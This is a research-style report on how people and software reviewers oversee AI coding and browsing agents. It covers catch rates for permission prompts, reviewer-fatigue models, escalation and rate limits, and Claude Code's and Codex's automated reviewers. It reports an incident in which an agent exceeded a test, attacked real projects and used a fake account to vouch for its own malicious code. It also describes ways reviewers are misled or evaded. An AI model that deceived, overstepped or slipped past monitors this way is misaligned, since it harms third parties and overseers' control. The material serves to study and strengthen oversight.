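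The testers were working on projects that were not their own, in an environment built for the study. Some may have approved dangerous commands because they reasoned that nothing there was worth protecting, rather than out of carelessness. A developer whose own files are at stake has more reason to read each command. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and a developer with a deadline has more reason to hurry. Developers' caution about their own files would have to make a very large difference to change the conclusion, because even if it tripled the catch rate, about 59% of the dangerous commands would still get through.

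Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment measured the group's catch rate but not any individual's. The 13.6% rate could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt and the others read none, or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. In the first case, a company could look for the careful people and give them the important reviews. In the second, it would have to change the prompts or reduce their number. Planting several commands per person would distinguish the two cases.

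It would also help to explain the decline from 17% to 5%. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among the testers who reached fifty. Habituation is still a likely cause, which many studies of repeated warnings and monitoring support, but the decline within one person could be smaller than the published figures suggest.

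The post gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so it can't show how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3% of safe commands, the share of all prompts that Claude Code's users refuse, they could tell the difference, but only weakly. (In signal detection terms, *d*′ would be about 0.8, compared with 2 in the earlier example.)

The comparison with airports suggests that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit of human attention, since screeners found 79% of real items hidden by people trying to get them through. But screeners review as their job, and they train for it, work in short shifts, get immediate feedback and face consequences for a low score. A developer who answers prompts in the middle of other work has none of these conditions.

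### Other experiments with people supervising agents

Smaller studies from 2026 found higher catch rates than Anthropic did, mostly under easier conditions:

| Study | Participants | How common the dangers were | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers doing a coding task | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 people programming with an agent | Hidden faults in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% found and fixed |
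| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | 20 people who only reviewed | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, approval of each action | People without a software background | 7 of 18 actions | About 60% |

The lowest figure comes from the study where danger was rarest and the participants had other work to do, which fits earlier findings on rare targets and competing tasks. This pattern is only rough, because the studies also differ in their participants, tasks and how hard the dangers were to spot.

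#### Reading more before deciding

In the experiment on consequence-based prompts described earlier, 80 unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four displays. People whose display explained an action's consequences refused more requests, both safe and unsafe. They were also better at telling the two apart, not just stricter. When all the decisions are treated as one reviewer's, *d*′, which measures this ability, rises from about 1.3 to 1.8.

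Participants also took longer with the new display, with a median of 33 seconds per decision compared with 16 seconds for the conventional prompt, and they rated the work as considerably more demanding. At 48 requests an hour, the share of a reviewer's time spent on reviews would rise from about 21% to 44%. Most reviewers could manage that, but someone who already spends more than half their time on 16-second reviews could not keep up.

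When a request's danger depended on several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the new display and 7 of 30 with a plain log of the agent's steps. A company should therefore include multi-step dangers among its planted requests, such as a request to send a harmless-looking file that the agent put together from confidential records.

#### Rules that hand the decision back

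Yan tested people who supervise agents for everyday tasks such as e-mail, travel and purchases. The 113 participants worked through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second had an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

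The people who wrote rules did worst. They blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

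This result doesn't fit well with the idea that fewer prompts lead to better review. The rule writers saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved more of the actions they should have refused. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected. Yan's explanation is that people state a preference without committing to it. That explains all the "ask" rules, but not the approvals that followed. The difference between 11 and 18 prompts may also be too small to matter, since Anthropic's testers did worst after 50.

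The figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of dangerous actions and the automated reviewer about 54%. This gap of about 6 points is much smaller than the 75-point gap in Anthropic's experiment. The automated condition imitated existing products in a simulation, so it provides little evidence about Anthropic's own reviewer. But the comparison shows that how much a person adds depends on the software they work alongside and the actions included in the test.

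#### Confident reviewers who miss the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues planted faults in finished code instead of dangerous commands in prompts, so their study covers review after the agent has done the work. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed them despite a hidden fault. One hidden fault made a billing program ignore refunds. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

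Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Asking reviewers whether they are sure is therefore no substitute for testing them. Time spent was more informative, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they found the fault and 5.8 when they missed it.

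Very few participants had skipped checking altogether. The 43 failures break down like this:

- In 6, the participant relied on the automatic checks alone.
- In 23, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.
- In 5, the participant tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there.
- In 5, the participant produced output that revealed the fault and did not recognise it.
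- In 4, the participant recognised the fault but failed to fix it.

A log would show plenty of activity in every group except the first. Those groups needed to know what to test, and more effort would not necessarily have helped them. For example, charging a customer and then refunding the same amount should leave a balance of zero, and testing this would have exposed the billing fault at once.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came straight after one that had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, one planted failure a month would do little to keep reviewers attentive.

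Feedback may have a longer effect. After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain part of the improvement, but the finding still supports telling reviewers their results, as airports do, once the company has measured their performance without feedback.

The difficulty of the planted faults affected the results as much as anything the participants did. Participants fixed 75% of the billing faults but only 8% of those in a task called Conflicts. A company could largely determine its score by choosing easier or harder faults, so it should settle on the set before testing and report results for easy and hard cases separately.

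### A case in which people stopped an agent

People do sometimes stop a dangerous action by an AI agent in real life. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes one such case from July 2026 in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had given agents a hacking exercise with open internet access and with the developers' safety filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of these actions.

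In the most serious case, an agent submitted a harmful change to myNetwork, a public program for scanning networks, and the program's maintainer refused it. Reuters (2026) reports that an outsider, Sinan Can Demir, was the first to spot the danger. Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to contribute to when he noticed hidden code that would install malicious software, and he posted a warning.

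The agent insisted that the change was harmless and used a second account, under the name of an invented German engineer, to agree with itself. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it. Both confirmed his suspicion, and the maintainer closed the request.

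This success is weak evidence about permission prompts. A single catch would be between six and seven times as likely if reviewers caught 90% of such changes as if they caught 13.6%, so it counts in favour of the kind of review Demir did. But unlike someone answering a permission prompt, he had no task waiting on the change, could take as long as he liked, and could test the code safely before deciding. He also had help from an AI model, so the case doesn't show what a person would have caught alone.

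The people responsible for the agent did not stop it in time. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut everything down within an hour. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

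Testers in Anthropic's experiment saw a dangerous command, but no agent tried to talk them out of their conclusions, as one did with Demir. A company whose reviewers can question the agent should plant some requests that come with a confident but false explanation, and check whether a reviewer who was right at first still refuses after reading it.

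## Choosing which actions a person should see

A reviewer who misses most dangers when shown every action may catch more when shown fewer. Each prompt uses up some attention, so a prompt about a routine test run can leave less for a later one about a database. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats escalation, sending an action to a person instead of letting it run, as drawing on a limited budget of attention. The argument is plausible, but the book gives no measurements of review depth or missed defects to support it.

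### A model of a reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns the idea into a simple model. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run, and the rest go to a person. This person catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, they lose 2 percentage points of reliability with each further review, until they reach 20%:

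reliability at review *n* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − capacity))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, 50% reliable at the 50th, and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards.

If the software escalates too little, dangerous actions run without anyone seeing them. If it escalates too much, they reach a reviewer who is already worn out. Turan simulated this trade-off with 125 actions by coding agents:

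| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if a person reviews everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan's study had no human participants. Turan assumed a fatigue curve, and the finding that full review is less safe follows from the shape of that curve. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which is optimistic, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of planted commands early in a session.

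Escalating 64% of actions is probably much too high a target for ordinary work, where perhaps one action in several hundred is dangerous. Turan chose mostly hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block. When two thirds of actions are dangerous, even a system with a perfect ranking has to escalate about two thirds to cover them.

The risk labels are debatable. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately on which actions were risky, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less. An organisation that wants to escalate risky actions has to decide whose idea of risk to use.

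### When reviewing fewer actions catches more

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. The reviewer's reliability averages about 56% over all 100 actions, so they catch about that share of the dangerous ones if those are spread evenly through the queue.

Now suppose software ranks the actions by risk and the reviewer sees only the top 40. The reviewer's average reliability rises to 94%. If those 40 include 80% of the dangerous actions, the reviewer catches 0.80 × 94%, or about 75%, of all dangerous actions.

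The advantage disappears when the top 40 include only 59% of the dangerous actions, because 0.59 × 94% is about 56%. A random 40 would include 40% of them, so a ranking has to be much better than chance to be safer than showing the reviewer everything.

Other arrangements do even better on the same assumptions:

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions caught |
| --- | --- |
| One reviewer sees 40 actions chosen at random | 38% |
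| One reviewer sees all 100 in order of arrival | 56% |
| One reviewer sees only the 40 ranked riskiest | 75% |
| One reviewer sees all 100, with the 40 ranked riskiest first | 81% |
| Two reviewers see 50 each, in order of arrival | 87% |

In this model, reviewing safe requests does harm only when it tires the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. Someone who reviews finished work can sort it by risk and start with the riskiest. This is impossible when a person must approve each action, because the agent doesn't make its next request until the current one is answered.

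The gains shrink if the reviewer is poor to begin with. If a reviewer caught 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% afterwards, roughly as Anthropic's testers did, reviewing everything would catch 11%, and reviewing only the 40 actions ranked riskiest would catch about 14%. Yan's experiment also gives some reason for caution, because people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts but did worse than people who approved every action.

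A policy that escalates too much is also easier to attack. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the policy escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it escalates 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the chance rises above zero, and about 250 to reach the maximum of 80%.

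*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes limiting the rate of escalation for this reason. Too many requests would automatically narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. This is safer than letting excess requests through, although an attacker could use it to stop legitimate work. The proposal does not settle how well approvers judge the requests that reach them.

### Ranking actions by possible damage

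A reasonable rule is to escalate an action when a review is likely to prevent more harm than it costs:

value of a review = chance that the action is wrong × damage it would do × reviewer's catch rate

Damage here means whatever remains after people have undone what they can. Suppose one file edit in ten is wrong, undoing it takes two minutes, and the reviewer catches half of such errors. A review saves 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 minutes on average, or six seconds, so it isn't worth doing if it takes a minute. A command to delete branches on a shared server might be wrong only one time in twenty. But if colleagues lose two working days (960 minutes) to a wrong deletion, the same review saves 24 minutes on average.

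Frequent mistakes can matter less than rare, irreversible ones. If reviewers don't have time for every worthwhile review, the actions where review adds the most value per minute should come first.

Singapore's government guidance on agents uses similar criteria for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and refused some high-risk tasks. These designs are sensible, but their descriptions don't show how many dangerous actions people catch.

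*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests a simpler way to sort actions, by whether they change anything.

That distinction misses some serious harm. Reading a password changes nothing, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that an agent cannot unread a secret. Among its reports where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% involved damage that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% involved damage that was easy to fix.

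Sorting actions by the name of the command is also unreliable, because it may not be clear what a routine-looking command will do. The study recommends rules about files instead. A rule that protects a folder of passwords applies to any command that would open it.

#### Learning the ranking from past decisions

Instead of writing rules, a developer could let software learn from their earlier answers. Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, a coding agent that does this. It scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how many parts of the program it affects, and how often the developer has refused similar actions. In the demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran with a note for later inspection, and those below 0.20 waited for the developer's answer.

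Shukla and colleagues tested this on 11 file changes with invented developers. For a cautious developer, an AI judge decided four changes needed a check-in. Hedwig asked for six check-ins, which covered all four changes, while Claude Code with written instructions asked for two and missed two of the four. For a permissive developer who needed no check-ins, Hedwig still asked for four. The test was a single run with simulated decisions, so it shows that the mechanism works but not that it makes real developers safer.

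A bigger worry is that when a tired developer approves prompts without reading them, their history looks like trust, and the agent will ask them less. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which might help, although a long pause is weak evidence of care. It would be safer to loosen the rules only after using planted requests to confirm that the developer reads prompts before approving them. Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether a change can be reversed, which a version for risky work would need to do.

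### Approving plans

Plan approval replaces many small decisions with one larger one. A person reviewing a plan can catch a mistaken goal but not a faulty command, as the branch example showed.

An agent can execute a good plan badly. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 235 of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan (33%) ended with the wrong result. Usually the agent either chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, or failed to produce a valid action. Newer agents execute plans more reliably, so the figure is out of date.

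Agents also depart from plans. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' reports of failures, and 11.5% described an agent deviating from the expected course, such as a plan the user had accepted. Because this is a share of reported failures, it doesn't show how often agents deviate.

Plan approval would protect people better if the harness compared each action with the plan and escalated any departure. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a strict version of this for single actions, in which a control outside the agent carries out only the exact action the person approved. This is harder to do for a whole plan because a plan rarely specifies every command, and somebody has to decide which differences matter.

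### Checking at milestones

A person can also check the work at intervals. In the survey by Shukla and colleagues, 11 of 21 developers preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when checking an agent's work saves time. They watched eight people use agents. Commonly, the person checked the result, looked for the first error, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after it. Checking more often takes more time but leaves less work to redo after an error.

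A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has 30 steps of one minute each, every step has a 5% chance of going wrong, and a check takes one minute. The person notices every error, and the agent then repeats all the steps since the last check. For stretches of *k* steps, the expected time is:

(30 ÷ *k*) × (*k* + 1) ÷ 0.95^*k*

| When the person checks | Expected time for the task |
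| --- | --- |
| Only at the end | 144 minutes |
| Every 10 steps | 55 minutes |
| Every 5 steps | 47 minutes |
| After every step | 63 minutes |

Zhou and colleagues then tested their own, more detailed model with 48 people. Intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. The experiment did not compare milestones with per-action approval.

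The calculation minimises time and assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. If step 7 sends an e-mail to every customer, a check after step 10 comes too late. Milestones chosen for safety should therefore come just before irreversible actions, even if that makes the intervals uneven.

### Reviewing a random sample

Every ranking places some kinds of dangerous actions too low, and a reviewer who sees only the top of the list will never find them. A random sample of the remaining actions can reveal them. In the earlier example, the ranking put 80% of the dangerous actions in the top 40, but a company can't know that figure without looking at some of the other 60.

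Sampling is a poor way to stop a single dangerous action, but it is better at finding mistakes that an agent repeats. If people review 5% of the unescalated actions and recognise 80% of the dangerous ones, each dangerous action has a 4% chance of being caught. If the agent makes the same dangerous mistake 50 times, the chance that a reviewer catches it at least once is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%.

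Showing that the ranking is good also takes a large sample. If one action in 500 is dangerous and the ranking misses 20% of those, about one in 1,500 of the unescalated actions is dangerous. A sample of 300 unescalated actions would probably contain no dangerous ones. Running known dangerous actions through the ranking would measure its miss rate faster, at least for the kinds of danger someone thought to include.

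### Reviewing actions in batches

With batching, the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows the person all the changes together. This reduces interruptions, and related changes are often easier to understand side by side. Batching is safe only if the changes don't take effect until the person accepts them.

YoloFS, the file system built for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, records an agent's edits and deletions separately and leaves the original files alone. The agent sees its own version of the files and can continue working. At the end, the user accepts or discards the changes, and the agent can't accept them itself. YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can go back one step without losing the whole session.

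In tests of YoloFS, Claude Code was given 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. With YoloFS, the agent detected the changes and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it treated the damage as normal, but the user could still restore the original files. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. The tests used scripted answers instead of people, so they don't show whether a user would have noticed the damage in those three tasks.

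People who check an agent's work may still miss its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) studied people who checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. In the first of three studies, each with 12 participants, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

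For the third study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. Still, it suggests that a summary can make people feel they have checked the agent's work more thoroughly than they have.

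Large batches of actions are probably harder to review well. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that the developers in their study could review work afterwards more easily because their tasks were small. An agent may do too much overnight for a person to review properly in one sitting.

### Letting the agent decide when to ask

An agent could choose when to involve a person, based on the action it is about to take and any estimate it has of its own uncertainty, but agents are often bad at recognising that they need help.

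In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for the information they need, using 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each task and gave the agent a way to ask for them. With all the facts, the models solved 75 to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 4 to 24%.

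Asking more questions is not enough, because irrelevant ones also use up attention. Trinh and colleagues therefore measured both the share of gaps that an agent asked about and the share of its questions that were relevant. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. On the programming tasks, the figures were 35% and 26%. Training a smaller model to ask better questions improved both the questions and its results on the tasks.

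Those models date from early 2026, but newer ones still have the problem. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) includes information tasks in which the user has left something out. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of these tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked a total of 609 questions, of which only 24% concerned something the user had left out and 53% concerned something the user had already said.

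Explicit instructions seem to help. When users asked to review an action first, the agents checked with them in 78% of cases, compared with 16% when users told the agents to act.

An agent can get the right result even when it should have asked the user what they meant. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined 78 successful runs on tasks with an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, the agent picked the right item while at least two interpretations were still plausible, so in effect it had guessed. A company that counted only successes would have concluded that the agent understood the request.

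These benchmarks test for missing information, which is only part of the problem. An agent that is certain the user meant the branches on the server won't ask. An agent's questions are a useful addition to fixed rules, but whether an irreversible action needs approval shouldn't depend on whether the agent asks.

### Controlling actions that are too fast to review

Some actions finish before anyone can read an approval prompt. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks, the traditional tools for such cases, may not work on agents that act at superhuman speed or do something irreversible. Slowing the agent down or delaying the effects of its actions gives a person more time.

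A rate limit caps how much an agent can do before someone responds:

greatest damage before a response = damage per action × actions per minute × response time in minutes

If an agent sends one e-mail a second and people need ten minutes to stop it, 600 e-mails go out. With a limit of one a minute, only ten go out. The limit has to apply to effects instead of commands, because one command can delete a thousand files and one e-mail can go to every customer. A rate limit also does not prevent a single catastrophic action.

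Delayed execution holds an action for a set time so that a person can cancel it. This works well for e-mails and payments, which can often wait, but only if someone looks before the time runs out. As the earlier queue calculation showed, a busy reviewer can easily miss a ten-minute deadline. For dangerous actions, the safer default is to cancel when nobody answers. YoloFS, for example, refuses requests to open protected files if the user doesn't respond in time.

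Undo lets people correct a mistake even if they didn't predict it. Google Cloud has recommended grouping an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together, which avoids leaving a task half reversed. But undo works only within the system that provides it, and Claude Code's saved copies of files have the same limit. YoloFS holds back changes to files so that users can undo them, and it also asks users before the agent reads something sensitive.

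Automatic stops halt the agent when a measurement crosses a limit, for example when it deletes more than 50 files or spends more than $500. They react faster than people, but somebody has to set the limit in advance. A full stop can also cause damage if it interrupts the agent halfway through moving data. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework therefore responds in stages. It first slows the agent's use of tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases. Any of these controls has to run outside the agent so that the agent can't switch it off.

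### Making the remaining reviews better

Sending people fewer actions helps only if they examine the ones they get. Mitchell and colleagues compiled a list of measures for this, drawn mostly from research on other kinds of work:

- Deliberate friction makes reviewers think before they approve. They might record their own view before they see the agent's proposal, or answer a question such as what assumption the approval depends on.
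- Breaks, shifts and rotation limit how long one person reviews.
- Regular practice without AI keeps up the skills needed to judge the agent's work.
- Separating roles means that the reviewer doesn't benefit from an approval, and performance targets shouldn't reward speed over scrutiny.

Theirs is a position paper that calls for tests of these measures and does not report any. The evidence for each is quite different.

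Researchers have tested adding friction to the review of AI-generated plans, with mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI-generated plan and draft, some of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

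The group that considered assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, not against the group that had no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback than no questions. Asking both kinds did not help more, although participants rated the combination as the most helpful. A company therefore shouldn't add questions to its prompts just because reviewers say they find them helpful.

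Participants in the writing tasks also answered the questions only a few times, while a developer might see such questions dozens of times a day. People could get used to them as they do to permission prompts, so it makes sense to save friction for the few irreversible actions. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, which could lead them to switch the friction off.

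Rotating reviewers has a stronger basis in theory. In the allocation example, splitting 100 actions between two reviewers raised the share caught from 56% to 87%, a larger gain than ranking produced. A single reviewer who recovered completely during a break after 50 actions would do equally well. But the model assumes that fatigue depends on the number of reviews. A new reviewer also has to learn what the agent has been doing, so rotation should work better for requests that make sense on their own than for the fortieth step of a complicated task.

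Practice addresses a problem that develops more slowly and would take months to evaluate. Role separation is easy to arrange in a bank, where a second employee can approve payments, but difficult for a developer working alone with an agent.

From the evidence on finished code, Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that reviewers need help recognising when what they have in front of them can't support the conclusion they are about to draw, and that they don't need to be constantly vigilant. For example, a prompt could say that the tests passed but none of them covered refunds.

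### When harmless actions add up

The main objection to selective review is that a series of actions can cause serious harm even if each one looks harmless. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a file and then publishes the file. A rule applied to one action at a time might allow all three. Harm can also build up through repetition. If an agent may issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, it can issue 500 refunds of $20, at a cost of $10,000, without a person reviewing any of them.

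The objection is correct, but reviewing every action doesn't solve the problem either. In the experiment on consequence-based prompts, participants missed some multi-step dangers even with a log of the steps. A tired reviewer who sees 500 refunds one at a time may approve each one for the same reason it passes the rule.

A running total can trigger review when repeated small actions add up. With a limit of $500 a day, the agent could issue 25 refunds of $20 before the next one went to a person for review. The same approach works for deleted files, messages to strangers and records copied from a database.

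Combinations of actions need rules that take account of what the agent has already done. Publishing a file may be low-risk at the start of a session but high-risk after the agent has opened a folder of passwords, so opening that folder should change how the harness treats publishing. Such rules cover only the combinations that somebody anticipated. For the rest, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests having an AI model judge whether a sequence of permitted actions bypassed a control, with people checking the model's judgements and making the final decision. Random samples should also include some whole sessions, because a reviewer who sees only isolated actions can't recognise a pattern.

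Harm spread across several agents is harder to catch. Ten agents that each have a $500 daily limit can together refund $5,000 a day, so the limit has to apply to their combined total. More generally, every agent can follow its rules while their combined actions are dangerous, a problem Turan regards as largely unexplored.

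## Letting software review routine actions

When people review only the riskiest actions, the rest either run unchecked or need another kind of check. Coding agents increasingly rely on an automated reviewer, software that allows or blocks their actions in place of a person. The reviewer is usually another AI model. It can check actions at any hour without getting bored, but it makes mistakes, and the people who rely on it may not notice when it fails.

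### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic released its automated reviewer for Claude Code, called auto mode, as a preview in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, prohibit it or require a permission prompt.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review.
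3. It sends everything else to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to continue.

Project edits skip the reviewer because users can inspect them later with version control, which keeps a history of changes to the code.

The reviewer is a language model that makes up to two checks. The first produces only a yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first check would block the action, the model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first check, so few need the slower second one. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. The first check alone blocked 8.5% of safe actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%.

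The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier actions, because a file or web page might contain text meant to mislead it.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, a reviewer that can't see results can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. When Anthropic included the agent's explanations and results, the reviewer caught less overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the user authorised. The reviewer caught the most overreach when it saw only the actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

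In the earlier example, the reviewer would see the request to "clean up old branches" and the command to delete them from the server. Anthropic says the reviewer would block the command because the request is vague and the deletion can't be undone. A specific request can change the decision. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "force-push this branch" does.

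Auto mode returns to permission prompts after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and resumes once the user approves the action. If no user is present, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

People who want to decide certain actions themselves can add a rule that always prompts them for approval, such as before the agent pushes any code to a shared server. They can also tell the agent "don't push until I review". The software reviewer treats that as a reason to block a push, but the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long transcript, so a rule is safer.

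### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's Codex relies more on the sandbox. Its Auto-review feature considers only requests to do something that the sandbox or another approval setting would otherwise stop, such as reaching a blocked website. The reviewer is a separate Codex agent with the single job of deciding on the request. OpenAI documents these differences from Claude Code:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
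| --- | --- | --- |
| What runs without review | Reading, and edits to most project files | Anything the sandbox and approval settings already allow |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, project instructions and the agent's actions | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, its relevant actions and their results |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

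Codex's reviewer could check where the job number came from, but it also reads text that the agent or an outsider wrote. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

In the snapshot of OpenAI's use described earlier, the agent found a safer route after four of the reviewer's seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

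Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. Such an agent could make a harmful request look routine, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a configuration OpenAI uses for its own work, which combines the reviewer with an enforced sandbox and restrictions on which websites agents can reach.

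### What the March error rates mean at scale

Anthropic's March tests also included 52 real cases of overreach. The reviewer missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

Some of these misses came from the second check, which reduced false alarms but also allowed dangerous actions that the first check would have stopped. The first check alone missed only 6.6%.

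In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force push, or treat approval of one action as covering a later, similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

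Small error rates can still produce many errors. Suppose 100,000 actions a day reach the reviewer. With *d*, *c* and *f* again standing for the share of dangerous actions, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

misses = 100,000 × *d* × (1 − *c*)

false alarms = 100,000 × (1 − *d*) × *f*

With a catch rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the daily results are:

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Dangerous actions | Caught | Missed | Safe actions blocked |
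| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | about 8 | about 2 | 400 |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the software reviewer blocks about 483 actions a day, and fewer than one in five of those blocks is justified. People would probably still do far worse. If they caught 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they would miss about 86 of the 100 dangerous actions each day. At ten seconds per prompt, their reviews would also take 278 hours a day.

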